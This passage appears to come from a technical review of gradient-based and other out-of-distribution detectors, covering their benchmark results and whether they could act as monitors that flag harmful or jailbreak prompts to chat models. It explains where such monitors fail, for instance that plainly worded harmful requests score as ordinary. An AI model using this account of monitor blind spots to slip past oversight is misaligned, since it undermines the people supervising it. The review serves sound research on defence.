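**One number per layer.** Dauncey and colleagues computed parts of the Fisher matrix for layers small enough to allow it. The diagonal entries were on average about five times as large as the others. They therefore treat each layer's matrix as a single unknown constant multiplied by the identity matrix, and treat different layers as independent. The method has four steps:

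1. Set aside some normal data that the model hasn't trained on.
2. For each held-out input or batch, add up the log-likelihoods, run one backward pass, and record the logarithm of the squared gradient norm of each layer, log fⱼ.
3. Calculate the mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ of these values for each layer.
4. For a new input or batch, compute the same values and add up the squared deviations.

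Apart from a constant, the anomaly score is

score = Σⱼ (log fⱼ − μⱼ)² / (2σⱼ²)

The logarithm of a chi-square variable with many degrees of freedom is approximately normal, which justifies using a mean and a standard deviation. The unknown constant for each layer cancels because it shifts log fⱼ and μⱼ by the same amount. The score also rises when a gradient is unusually small, so the method could in principle detect the input at the mean that a one-sided test misses.

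A factor of five is weaker support for this approximation than it may seem. In a layer with 1,000 parameters, each row of the matrix has 999 off-diagonal entries. If each is a fifth as large as the diagonal entry, their absolute values add up to about 200 times that entry. The gradient norms of neighbouring layers were also strongly correlated, so the score partly counts the same evidence twice, though the correlation faded quickly with distance. The main argument for the method is therefore its performance.

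**Kronecker-factored.** Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, arrived at the Fisher norm by a different route. They asked how much the model's fit would improve if it could adjust its parameters after adding the new input to its N training examples. For a small adjustment Δ, the improvement is approximately

gᵀΔ − (N/2) ΔᵀFΔ

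The best adjustment is F⁻¹g/N, and the resulting improvement is proportional to gᵀF⁻¹g. The model can therefore still learn a lot from an input with a large Fisher norm.

Their detector, ROSE, keeps some of the correlations within each layer. The gradient of a fully connected layer, like that of GradNorm's last layer, is a product of activations and error signals, so ROSE approximates the layer's Fisher matrix by combining two smaller matrices, one for the correlations among activations and one for those among error signals. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full Fisher matrix has a trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have a million each. ROSE uses them to find the main directions of variation, then measures the average squared gradient along each direction. It standardises the score for each layer and reports the highest, so one unusual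 layer is enough to flag an input.

Choi and colleagues tested ROSE on single images. With a variational autoencoder (VAE, another type of generative model) trained on CIFAR-10, ROSE had an AUROC of 0.907 against SVHN, compared with 0.081 for the likelihood. Its AUROC was 0.778 against CelebA (celebrity faces) and only 0.526 against LSUN (scenes). With a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST (clothing), every AUROC was above 0.99. But with a Glow model trained on the same clothing images, ROSE scored 0.562 against handwritten digits and 0.518 against handwritten Japanese characters, both close to guessing. ROSE's performance evidently depends as much on the model as on the unfamiliar images.

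ROSE processed about 110 images a second on one graphics card, compared with about 2.5 for an earlier method that actually retrained part of the model on each image.

**Sketched low-rank.** Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021), in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, keep correlations across the whole network but only in the most important directions. Their detector, SCOD, works on networks that predict a label or a number, so its Fisher matrix describes how changes to the weights affect that prediction. For a network with one output whose gradient is g, the score is proportional to

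‖g‖² − Σᵢ wᵢ (uᵢᵀg)²

The uᵢ are the k directions in which changing the weights most affects predictions on the training data, and each wᵢ is between 0 and 1, closer to 1 for the more influential directions. The score is roughly the part of the gradient that the training data don't account for.

SCOD finds these directions without building the full matrix by multiplying it by random matrices in a single pass through the training data, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of parameters instead of its square. Sharma and colleagues report that SCOD often matched or beat an ensemble of five separately trained networks. Applying it to only the last layers was faster and often more accurate than applying it to the whole network. On CIFAR-10, the whole-network version had an AUROC above 0.9 but did worse than simply measuring how uncertain the network's output was.

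Some newer work avoids the weights altogether. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) treats a network's internal features as if they were the parameters, so its Fisher matrix has only one row and column per feature. It uses this matrix to explain why its method suppresses features with large gradients, not to define a norm. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) detects unusual situations for systems that predict how objects will move. It uses a plain norm of the gradient with respect to a single layer's input, so differences in scale between layers don't arise.

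### Single images and batches of five

Dauncey and colleagues tested their layer-wise method on five image datasets: SVHN, CelebA, CIFAR-10, GTSRB (traffic signs) and ImageNet32 (a low-resolution version of ImageNet). They trained a model on each dataset and tested it against the other four, which makes 20 pairings. For comparison, they ran the typicality test on the same models. The table gives the mean AUROC over the 20 pairings.

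| Model | Input | Typicality | Layer-wise gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | Single image | 0.726 | 0.852 |
| Glow | Batch of five | 0.845 | 0.969 |
| Diffusion | Single image | 0.704 | 0.726 |
| Diffusion | Batch of five | 0.813 | 0.879 |

On single images, the gradient method did better in 17 of the 20 pairings with Glow but only 10 with the diffusion model. Dauncey and colleagues suggest that this is because Glow has more layers for the method to use. The diffusion tests also used only one step of the model's 1,000-step likelihood calculation, because the full calculation took about a minute per image. Both methods did poorly on a VAE that generated low-quality images.

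The averages hide some large differences between single images and batches. When tested on CelebA, the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.5155 for single images and 0.9525 for batches of five. For the Glow model trained on ImageNet32, the AUROC rose from 0.2997 to 0.8514. Its single-image AUROC was below 0.5, which means the detector usually scored a CelebA face as less anomalous than a normal image.

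The likely reason is that the method adds up the gradients in a batch before taking the norm. If the gradients have an average m and vary randomly around it with total variance v, the expected squared norm for a batch of B inputs is

B² ‖m‖² + B v

For normal inputs, m should be close to zero, so mostly the second term remains. The gradients of unfamiliar images from the same collection may share a direction. In a batch of five, the shared part counts 25 times and the random part only five. A single face can therefore have a gradient of ordinary size even when five faces together show a consistent direction.

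This advantage depends on all five images coming from the same unfamiliar source. If only one of five unrelated prompts were harmful, the detector would have a much weaker signal. A monitor could group prompts by account, but one that has to decide whether to block a single prompt can't wait for four more. The single-image results are therefore more relevant to that task. Even they may overstate how well the detector would work on prompts, because a face differs from a photograph of a truck more obviously than many harmful prompts differ from benign ones.

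Scoring inputs in batches doesn't always help much, either. When Bergamin and colleagues tried pairs of images, the AUROC of the diagonal method rose only from 0.641 to 0.656 on one CIFAR-10 model tested against SVHN.

### Applying this to a chat model

Dauncey and colleagues list large language models among the cases that still need testing. The theory depends on several conditions that a chat model only partly meets.

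The initial training of a language model approximately maximises the likelihood of a broad collection of documents, but the prompts that people send to a chatbot are a different kind of text. The gradients of ordinary prompts therefore needn't average to zero, even for a perfectly trained model.

Developers then usually train the model further to produce replies that people prefer. This stage doesn't aim to maximize the probability of any body of text, so the parameters are no longer maximum-likelihood estimates for the original documents, and they never were for users' prompts. The chi-square formula therefore can't be trusted to give the false positive rate. A developer could still set the threshold from a sample of benign prompts, but its reliability would depend on the quality of the sample.

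Prompt length affects the size of the gradient, a problem that didn't arise in the image tests because all images in a test had the same number of pixels. The log-likelihood gradient of a text is a sum over its tokens. If the text follows the model's own distribution, each token's contribution has mean zero given the tokens before it, so the expected squared norm grows roughly in proportion to length. A 1,000-token prompt would have a squared norm about 100 times that of a 10-token prompt, even if it were otherwise ordinary.

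Dividing the gradient by the number of tokens gives short prompts the larger norms instead, because averages over fewer tokens vary more. The exact Fisher norm would avoid this by using a separate matrix for each length. A developer using the layer-wise method would need separate means and standard deviations for different lengths, or some other correction.

The size of the matrix rules out an exact calculation. For a model with seven billion parameters, the full matrix would take up about 200 million terabytes. The approximations are more manageable:

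- A diagonal needs seven billion numbers, or 28 gigabytes at four bytes each.
- The Kronecker method needs about three times as many numbers as there are weights when a layer has equally many inputs and outputs, and more when it doesn't.
- A low-rank method that keeps 100 directions needs 2.8 terabytes, because each direction is as long as the list of parameters. SCOD also runs one backward pass per output, and a language model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens at every position.
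- The layer-wise method needs only two numbers per layer, plus a backward pass for each prompt.

Storage is therefore not an obstacle to the layer-wise method. This method also relies least on the chi-square theory, because it estimates what is normal from held-out data. However, it assumes that parameters within a layer have gradients of similar size and are mostly uncorrelated. Dauncey and colleagues checked this on small parts of image models, and it may not hold for the much larger weight matrices of a chat model.

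## Image benchmarks and independent re-tests

GradNorm ranked first in its designers' own tests but second to last of 20 detectors in part of a later test by another group. The two groups used different networks and some different images, so the comparison gives some idea of how well a detector's performance carries over to a new setting.

### GradNorm's own results

Huang and colleagues compared GradNorm with four older detectors, using a ResNetv2-101 trained on ImageNet. The unfamiliar images came from iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes) and Textures (surface patterns), in categories that ImageNet lacks. GradNorm had an average FPR95 of 54.7% and AUROC of 0.863, compared with 71.0% and 0.827 for the energy score, the best of the older detectors. GradNorm was clearly better, but it still accepted more than half of the unfamiliar images on average.

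With a small network, ResNet-20, trained on CIFAR-10, GradNorm's average AUROC was 0.931 and energy's was 0.926. GradNorm's results varied widely across test sets. Its AUROC was 0.999 on small crops from LSUN but 0.852 on Places365, where energy had 0.906 and maximum confidence had 0.860. Maximum confidence is the simplest detector in the field and uses the network's highest class probability as its score.

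Some of Huang and colleagues' other experiments already suggested that GradNorm's lead might not hold everywhere. On DenseNet-121, a different ImageNet network, its lead over energy in average AUROC shrank to 0.881 against 0.873. Among five networks from one family, GradNorm's average FPR95 was 55.8% on the best and 66.2% on the largest. Huang and colleagues suggest that very large networks make the gradients of familiar and unfamiliar images harder to tell apart. They don't give energy scores for the larger networks, so it is unclear whether GradNorm kept its lead there.

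### The OpenOOD re-test

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested about 40 methods on a common set of benchmarks. Earlier results were hard to compare because researchers had used many different combinations of datasets. Some had also tuned their detectors on the same unfamiliar images they used for the final test.

The benchmark divides unfamiliar images into near-OOD and far-OOD. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which show other kinds of individual objects. The far-OOD images come from MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365, which differ from CIFAR-10 in subject and low-level appearance. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for this distinction, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the unfamiliar images for ImageNet by how difficult they were for existing detectors. Low near-OOD scores on ImageNet therefore partly reflect how the images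 were sorted.

The table gives their AUROCs. ImageNet-200 is a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | GradNorm | Maximum confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.549 | 0.880 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.576 | 0.907 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.701 | 0.803 | 0.809 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.691 | 0.778 | 0.798 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 0.728 | 0.833 | 0.825 |
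| ImageNet-200 | Far | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.909 |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 0.730 | 0.760 | 0.759 |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | 0.903 | 0.852 | 0.895 |

On CIFAR-10, GradNorm was barely better than guessing. Only one of the 20 detectors that work on an ordinary trained classifier did worse. GradNorm beat maximum confidence only on far-OOD images for the full ImageNet, the setting closest to Huang and colleagues' main test. Even there, it beat energy by less than 0.01, and five of the other detectors scored higher.

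The two papers' FPR95 figures aren't comparable. Zhang and colleagues count unfamiliar images as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar images that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. AUROC is the same whichever class is counted as positive.

### Why GradNorm failed on CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues don't explain the drop from 0.931, but their figures rule out some explanations.

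Bad luck in training is unlikely to explain GradNorm's poor results. Across three training runs, the standard deviation of its AUROC was about 0.01 on near-OOD images and 0.03 on far-OOD images. A programming error is also unlikely, because GradNorm did well on ImageNet in the same benchmark.

The change of test images can't be the whole explanation either. Three of the four far-OOD collections, SVHN, Textures and Places365, were also in Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, where GradNorm's AUROC averaged 0.909 on them. Zhang and colleagues replaced the LSUN crops with MNIST. For the average of the four to be 0.576, the three shared collections can have averaged at most 0.767, and that is if GradNorm had ranked every MNIST image on the wrong side of every CIFAR-10 image. GradNorm must therefore have done much worse on images it had previously handled well. (The same argument doesn't work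 for CIFAR-100. There, an AUROC of about 0.49 on MNIST would account for the far-OOD result without any change on the other three.)

Both groups trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data, and started from the same learning rate, though they lowered it on different schedules. The remaining difference is the network, since Huang and colleagues used ResNet-20, which has about 270,000 parameters, and Zhang and colleagues used ResNet-18, which has about 11 million despite the lower number in its name. This difference in size fits with GradNorm's decline on larger ImageNet networks.

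GradNorm's formula suggests how the network could matter so much. If only one of the C classes has a probability above 1/C, the output term simplifies to

2 × (highest probability − 1/C)

In that case, the output term ranks images exactly as maximum confidence does. Maximum confidence worked well on the CIFAR-10 networks, with AUROCs of 0.880 and 0.907, so the problem probably comes from the other factor, the hidden norm.

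When nearly all of a network's predictions are confident, small differences in the hidden norm decide most of GradNorm's ranking. For example, a ten-class network might give a familiar image a highest probability of 0.999 and an unfamiliar one 0.95. Maximum confidence ranks them correctly. GradNorm's output terms for the two images are 1.798 and 1.70, a difference of less than 6%, so if the unfamiliar image has a hidden norm 6% larger, GradNorm ranks them in the wrong order.

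Park and colleagues provide some indirect support. They also used ResNet-18 on the OpenOOD version of CIFAR-10, and they tried dividing the hidden state by its norm before computing various scores. This raised the AUROC of maximum confidence from 0.898 to 0.920, and that of FOLD, their own curvature score, from 0.897 to 0.925. On CIFAR-10, the size of the hidden state was evidently hurting detection more than it helped. On ImageNet-200, the same change cut FOLD's AUROC from 0.878 to 0.622.

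This explanation remains a hypothesis. A direct test would measure the AUROC of the hidden norm alone on both the ResNet-20 and the ResNet-18. In any case, GradNorm doesn't always fail on CIFAR-10 in independent tests, since Igoe and colleagues got a near-perfect result against SVHN.

### Shifted but legitimate images

An image can look unusual and still belong to a class the network knows. Zhang and colleagues added three sets of such images to the familiar examples in the ImageNet test: photographs with artificial corruption such as blur, pictures in other styles, and ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. A good detector should accept all of these and still flag images from unfamiliar classes.

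GradNorm's AUROC fell from 0.730 to 0.627 on near-OOD images and from 0.903 to 0.835 on far-OOD images. Maximum confidence fell further, from 0.760 to 0.608 on near-OOD images and from 0.852 to 0.723 on far-OOD images. GradNorm was now ahead on both. Most detectors lost more than 0.10 on near-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing detectors are likely to flag a legitimate image just because its appearance has changed.

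They repeated this test with versions of the ImageNet classifier trained on images altered in different ways, a common method for making networks more robust. All versions classified between 54% and 58% of the enlarged familiar set correctly. The far-OOD AUROC of maximum confidence ranged from 0.721 to 0.754, and that of GradNorm from 0.700 to 0.835. GradNorm did best on the network with standard training, and did worse than maximum confidence on the one trained with PixMix, a type of image alteration. A developer could therefore make the classifier slightly more accurate and lose most of GradNorm's advantage without noticing.

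### Transformers

Language models are transformers, while most of these image results come from convolutional networks, an older design that applies small filters across an image. Zhang and colleagues tested several detectors on two image transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. Both transformers classified ImageNet photographs more accurately than the convolutional network ResNet-50 (about 81% against 76%), but they were no better for detecting unfamiliar images. The two best detectors on ResNet-50, ASH and ReAct, alter the network's activations before computing a score, and they did much worse on the transformers. RMDS, which measures distances between hidden states, did much better on transformers than on ResNets. Zhang and colleagues suspect that researchers designed most detectors around convolutional networks.

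Seleznova and colleagues' own detector, GradPCA, ranked first in their test on ViT-B/16. This is encouraging for gradient methods, but the network was an image classifier, not a language model.

### Methods that use directions

Several later detectors check whether a gradient points in a direction typical of familiar images. Seleznova and colleagues tested three of them, their own GradPCA and two methods from 2023, alongside detectors that don't use gradients. Their paper is therefore an independent test of the two older methods.

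Like GradNorm, GradOrth, by Behpour and colleagues, uses the gradient of a loss with a uniform target. It collects hidden states from familiar images, finds the main directions in which they vary, and measures how much of a new image's gradient lies along those directions. Seleznova and colleagues object that GradOrth does not formally justify using directions from hidden states to analyse gradients. In the last layer, however, the gradient is the hidden state multiplied by the output error, so those directions do apply to it. The last-layer version of GradOrth also needs no backward pass.

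The other 2023 method, by Wu and colleagues, reduces each gradient from millions of numbers to one per class. It averages the gradients of the training images in each class and describes a new gradient by its components along these averages. A small additional network learns to classify images from this short description, and the detector applies the energy score to that network's output. Seleznova and colleagues point out that the class averages are generally neither at right angles to each other nor aligned with the main directions of variation.

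GradPCA avoids this problem by using the main directions in which the class averages differ. It relies on gradients being similar within a class, which is a form of neural tangent kernel alignment. The kernel is a table of the inner products between the gradients of every pair of training images.

The default version of GradPCA also works in the last layer. It differentiates a combination of the network's logits with respect to that layer's weights, and the resulting gradient is a copy of the last hidden state, rescaled or arranged by class. Seleznova and colleagues report that using gradients from more of the network improved results on CIFAR-10, but they consider this impractical for datasets with many classes.

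Their ImageNet test used two networks of similar design and accuracy, one pretrained on ImageNet-21K and the other trained only on the much smaller ImageNet-1K. The table gives average AUROCs over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures for some of the detectors. DICE discards the less important weights in the last layer before computing an energy score. CoRP looks for typical directions in hidden states. GAIA-A, the only detector here that takes gradients with respect to the input, looks for irregularities in them.

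| Detector | Uses gradients | Pretrained network | ImageNet-1K only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum confidence | No | 0.617 | 0.715 |
| Energy | No | 0.676 | 0.839 |
| DICE | No | 0.706 | 0.917 |
| CoRP | No | 0.788 | 0.787 |
| GAIA-A | Yes | 0.474 | 0.879 |
| GradOrth | Yes | 0.661 | 0.903 |
| Low-dimensional gradients | Yes | 0.736 | 0.780 |
| GradPCA | Yes | 0.821 | 0.902 |

GradOrth came second of 16 methods on the network trained only on ImageNet-1K and thirteenth on the pretrained one. GAIA-A went from a good result to slightly below chance. Low-dimensional gradients beat maximum confidence on both ImageNet networks, but on CIFAR-100 they did so only with a pretrained network. With a ResNet-34 trained directly on CIFAR-100, their AUROC was 0.766, compared with 0.821 for maximum confidence.

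Seleznova and colleagues explain such changes by the quality of a network's features. They say that detectors that look for regular structure in familiar images do best on pretrained networks, while detectors that look for signs of abnormal behaviour do best on networks trained from scratch. GradOrth looks for regular structure, and on CIFAR-100 it fits this explanation, scoring 0.929 on the pretrained network and 0.855 on the one trained from scratch. On ImageNet the pattern reversed, so the explanation isn't reliable enough for choosing a detector.

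GradOrth's poor result may be partly due to how it was tested. Its designers released no official code, so Seleznova and colleagues wrote their own version, which may differ from the original. They also used ImageNet-V2 for the familiar images. Zhang and colleagues count that dataset as shifted, so using it may have made the test harder for every method.

In its designers' own comparison, GradPCA was the most consistent detector, with results near the top on nearly every benchmark. Park and colleagues cite GradPCA but leave it out of their main comparison. Neither group compared the method from *Gradient Short-Circuit*, which suppresses features with large gradients.

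### Local flatness

In their June 2026 paper on FOLD, Park and colleagues first checked that curvature is informative by measuring it with respect to all the network's parameters on the OpenOOD datasets. On CIFAR-10, the largest curvature in any direction was about 6 times as high for near-OOD images as for familiar ones, and about 17 times as high for far-OOD images. The ratios were smaller on ImageNet-1K, at 1.7 and 2.8.

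FOLD's average AUROC over the four OpenOOD benchmarks was 0.872, compared with 0.863 for ReAct and 0.862 for a detector that measures the distance to the nearest familiar hidden states. Unlike GradNorm, FOLD did well on CIFAR-10 (0.925). On ImageNet-1K it scored 0.857, below ReAct (0.872) and ASH (0.887).

The best setting for FOLD's normalisation of the hidden state differs between datasets, so Park and colleagues also offer an automatic version that needs only familiar images. It deletes the logit of the correct class from each image's output to imitate an image from an unknown class, then picks the setting that best separates the real outputs from the imitations. The automatic version averaged 0.862, the same as the nearest-neighbour detector, so FOLD's lead over the older methods depends on choosing the setting manually.

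Performance again depended on the network. Park and colleagues tested FOLD on four other convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, using the same unfamiliar images each time. Its AUROC was 0.938 on one network and between 0.835 and 0.855 on the other three. Its average was 0.870, slightly above the 0.863 of a detector that uses only the largest logit. These results also come from FOLD's designers.

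### Setting a threshold in advance

Operators usually set a threshold from familiar inputs alone. Huang and colleagues' CIFAR results show that this reveals little about how well the threshold will detect unfamiliar inputs. The table gives GradNorm's FPR95 on each set of unfamiliar images, with one threshold per network.

| Unfamiliar images | CIFAR-10 network | CIFAR-100 network |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN crops | 0.2% | 1.1% |
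| SVHN | 17.8% | 76.8% |
| Textures | 37.7% | 57.8% |
| Places365 | 57.9% | 88.7% |

LSUN and Places365 are both collections of scenes, but GradNorm caught nearly all of the LSUN crops and missed most of the Places365 images. An operator who had tested only on LSUN would have greatly overestimated how well GradNorm detects Places365 images.

The false alarm rate is easier to control, but only while legitimate inputs stay the same. If their appearance changes, as in Zhang and colleagues' enlarged test, more than 5% of them may be wrongly flagged. Tehabsim and colleagues found the same problem with text when they applied thresholds set on curated instructions to real users' prompts.

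Replacing or retraining the network makes the old threshold unusable. GradNorm's score is proportional to the hidden norm, so a network whose activations are twice as large gives scores twice as high for the same predictions. GradPCA's score doesn't have this scaling problem, but its typical value for familiar images can still differ between networks. The operator can reset the threshold with a new sample of familiar inputs, but checking whether the detector still works also requires new scores for examples of what it should catch. GradOrth's fall from second place to thirteenth suggests that results from the previous network are a poor substitute for those scores.

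## Whether harmful prompts are anomalies for a language model

A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs could still be a poor misuse monitor, because a prompt can be unfamiliar without being harmful and harmful without being unfamiliar. The table gives an example of each combination. (Base64 is a standard way of rewriting text as a string of letters, digits and symbols.)

| | Benign | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
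| Familiar | A request to summarise a news article | A plainly worded request for a phishing email |
| Unfamiliar | A recipe in Faroese, or a question about repairing a rare organ pipe | The same phishing request, encoded in Base64 |

An anomaly score accepts the top row and flags the bottom row, so it misses the plain phishing request and wrongly flags the Faroese recipe. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because the phishing request scores about the same as the news article, and a threshold low enough to catch the request also flags the article.

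The number of errors depends on how many prompts fall in each cell. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 9,700 of 10,000 prompts are familiar and benign, 250 are unfamiliar and benign, 40 are harmful and plainly worded, and 10 are harmful and encoded. A perfect detector of unfamiliarity would flag the 250 unfamiliar benign prompts and the 10 encoded harmful ones, so its precision would be 3.8% (10 of 260) and its recall 20% (10 of 50). Recall would be much better if most misuse were encoded or otherwise strange, but the Faroese recipes would still cause false alarms.

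Whether a prompt is anomalous also depends on what it is compared with. A log-likelihood gradient depends on what the model learned from its training text, which for a large language model includes plenty of crime fiction and malware analysis, so a harmful request may be ordinary by comparison. The layer-wise method of Dauncey and colleagues also compares each gradient with a held-out sample, which an operator could fill with benign prompts. Harmful requests might then stand out more, but so would any kind of benign prompt missing from the sample.

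### Detectors that answer another question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that most OOD detectors don't even measure whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Some measure whether the network's hidden state is far from those of its training images, and others measure whether the network is unsure which of its known classes to choose.

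In one experiment, researchers trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. They scored each image by its Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from its hidden state to the nearest class average after rescaling each direction by how much hidden states normally vary in it. The AUROC for detecting dogs was 0.537, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so it gave them nearly the same hidden states.

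Larger networks have the same problem to a lesser degree. For several ImageNet networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on hidden states from both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector would not have the unfamiliar images to train on, yet even with them the classifier couldn't fully separate the two groups. On a difficult collection of unfamiliar objects, its error was still above 5% for the largest network, which was trained on internet-scale data.

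Another part of the error came from irrelevant directions. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to choose which directions to include in the Mahalanobis distance, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so familiar images alone aren't enough to determine which directions to use.

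Uncertainty was no more reliable. The networks' predictions were uncertain for photographs containing several objects, even though these came from ImageNet itself. Across 14 networks and three collections, maximum-confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar ones.

The one text experiment used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was 96.3% accurate on its own test data. Four detectors, each using a different uncertainty score, each accepted at least 95% of unfamiliar sentence pairs based on image captions, about as many as a detector that ignored its input would accept.

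Li and colleagues did not test gradient scores. Their argument applies most directly to GradNorm, which uses only the last hidden state and the output. It doesn't strictly apply to gradients from earlier layers, or even to hidden states, where a nonlinear detector might separate inputs that a linear classifier can't.

The dog experiment is also an imperfect analogy for misuse. A chat model's training data includes a great deal of text about crime, and its developers have usually trained it to refuse harmful requests. Its hidden states distinguish many of these requests from benign ones, which is why the probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini work. The more serious problem seems to be that a prompt's gradient can be unusual because of its language, length, topic or formatting, and a sample of benign prompts doesn't show which gradient directions are related to harm.

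### Modelling only the benign side

Generative models don't avoid the problem, according to Li and colleagues. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x comes from the unfamiliar source are proportional to

p(x | unfamiliar source) / p(x | familiar source)

A model of familiar data gives only the denominator of the likelihood ratio. For misuse, the numerator would be the probability that someone with a harmful purpose writes exactly this prompt, and a sample of benign prompts contains no information about that probability.

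Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, unfamiliar ones a normal distribution with mean 2, and both have variance 1. A detector flags inputs that have a low likelihood under its model. The AUROC is about 0.855 with the correct model of the familiar inputs, but it approaches 0.921 with a badly wrong model whose mean is far below zero, because larger numbers are always less likely under that model.

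They found the same conflict in experiments with real models. They fitted a simple density model to the hidden states of an ImageNet network, and detection improved steadily as they made the fit worse. Among generative models of celebrity faces, those with the best likelihoods weren't the best at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

They also describe a model trained on 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, the average dog breed is 100 times as rare as the average cat breed, so a model that captures the frequency of each breed will typically make a dog look about 100 times as anomalous as a cat. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the detector is for. Someone looking for other animals would want a model with only two categories, dog and cat. A misuse monitor would similarly need a representation that leaves out most differences between benign prompts,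 but a gradient over billions of parameters reflects nearly all of them.

Lily Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) showed more generally, in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, that no test of single inputs works against every alternative distribution. Seleznova and colleagues make much the same point in their theorem about detectors. A gradient norm, for example, could not separate harmful prompts from benign ones if the norms of both followed the same distribution, however different the prompts were in content.

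The limit means that fitting a detector only to benign text can't guarantee that it will catch misuse, although it doesn't show that real harmful prompts form such a collection. Someone still has to assume, or preferably measure, how the detector scores harmful prompts.

*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) summarises another claim from the same 2021 paper, that generative detectors fail because of errors in the models' estimates. Nalisnick and colleagues had instead attributed the failure to the difference between probable and typical inputs. If estimation error were the whole explanation, better models should be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues' results are evidence against a simple version of that explanation, though none of their models was close to perfect.

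### The case for learning only what is safe

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Trust the Typical*. They argue that a detector should learn what safe prompts look like and flag everything else, because attackers keep inventing new attacks and defenders who catalogue them will always be behind. They also argue that jailbreaks have to depart from natural language to work, which would make them anomalies.

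Their detector, T3, uses no gradients. Three embedding models turn each prompt into lists of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each embedding, T3 compares the prompt with a reference set of safe prompts in four ways:

- **Precision** is 1 if the prompt falls in the neighbourhood of at least one safe prompt, and 0 otherwise. A safe prompt's neighbourhood is a ball just large enough to contain its k nearest safe neighbours.
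- **Density** depends on how many of these neighbourhoods the prompt falls in.
- **Recall** is the share of safe reference prompts in the new prompt's own neighbourhood, which extends to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts under test.
- **Coverage** is 1 if that neighbourhood contains any safe reference prompt at all.

This gives 12 numbers per prompt. T3 fits a standard anomaly detector, either a Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine (SVM), to the numbers for safe prompts, so it needs no harmful examples. For the main tests, Ganguly and colleagues used about 40,000 safe prompts from public collections such as Alpaca and Dolly.

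Their main figure, FPR95, is almost certainly the share of harmful prompts that T3 accepts when it accepts 95% of safe ones, which fixes the false alarm rate at 5% throughout. They define it as the share of safe prompts that T3 flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones, but the published numbers don't fit that definition. In a test with 250 safe and 46 harmful prompts, the rate was 4.35%, which is 2 of the harmful prompts but not a whole number of the safe ones. In another test, with 1,500 safe and 600 toxic prompts, the rate was 22.17%, which is 133 of the toxic prompts but again not a whole number of the safe ones.

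The table gives results for the SVM version and, in the last column, for a plain Mahalanobis distance, which Ganguly and colleagues also fitted only to safe prompts. The first two test sets contain toxic comments and posts, and the others contain harmful requests or jailbreaks.

| Test set | T3, FPR95 | T3, AUROC | Mahalanobis, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 2.0% | 0.994 | 0.726 |
| Civil Comments | 17.2% | 0.968 | 0.623 |
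| AdvBench | 17.3% | 0.958 | 0.272 |
| JailbreakBench | 45.4% | 0.862 | 0.536 |
| HarmBench | 58.5% | 0.810 | 0.415 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 68.0% | 0.759 | 0.224 |
| BeaverTails | 87.6% | 0.608 | 0.252 |
| XSTest | 87.6% | 0.580 | 0.229 |

T3 performs impressively on toxic language but much less well on requests and jailbreaks. Even there, it had a lower FPR95 than every trained safety classifier in the comparison on three of the six sets. On HarmBench, a version of the small safety classifier LlamaGuard did better, with an FPR95 of 36.0%.

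The Mahalanobis results are more relevant to gradients, because the squared distance has the same form as the squared Fisher norm, with the prompt's embedding minus the average embedding in place of the gradient, and the covariance of the embeddings in place of the Fisher matrix. On five of the six sets of requests and jailbreaks, its AUROC was below 0.5, meaning that harmful prompts were usually closer to the average safe prompt than other safe prompts were. One possible reason is that many harmful test prompts are short and conventionally phrased, while the safe prompts are more varied. The harmful prompts in these five sets were generally not anomalies by this measure, though gradients might behave differently.

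### What T3 may be detecting

Most of the tests took their safe prompts from the same general pool of instructions, regardless of which harmful prompts they used. OffensEval and several other toxicity sets consist of social media posts, so a detector could separate them from the instructions by style rather than toxicity.

The same doubt applies to languages. T3's AUROC against toxic text was between 0.977 and 0.982 in each of 14 languages, which Ganguly and colleagues take as evidence that harm looks similar in all of them. They report no separate result for benign prompts in those languages, so the high scores could also come from flagging any text that isn't in English.

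OR-Bench is a fairer test, since its safe prompts were chosen to resemble harmful ones. The SVM version had an AUROC of 0.934 and an FPR95 of 25.2%, and the mixture version had an FPR95 of 22.2%. These are good results for a detector fitted without harmful examples. However, Ganguly and colleagues fitted it to 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts, so the benign test prompts resembled its training data. The test therefore doesn't measure how many of them a detector fitted to Alpaca and Dolly would have flagged.

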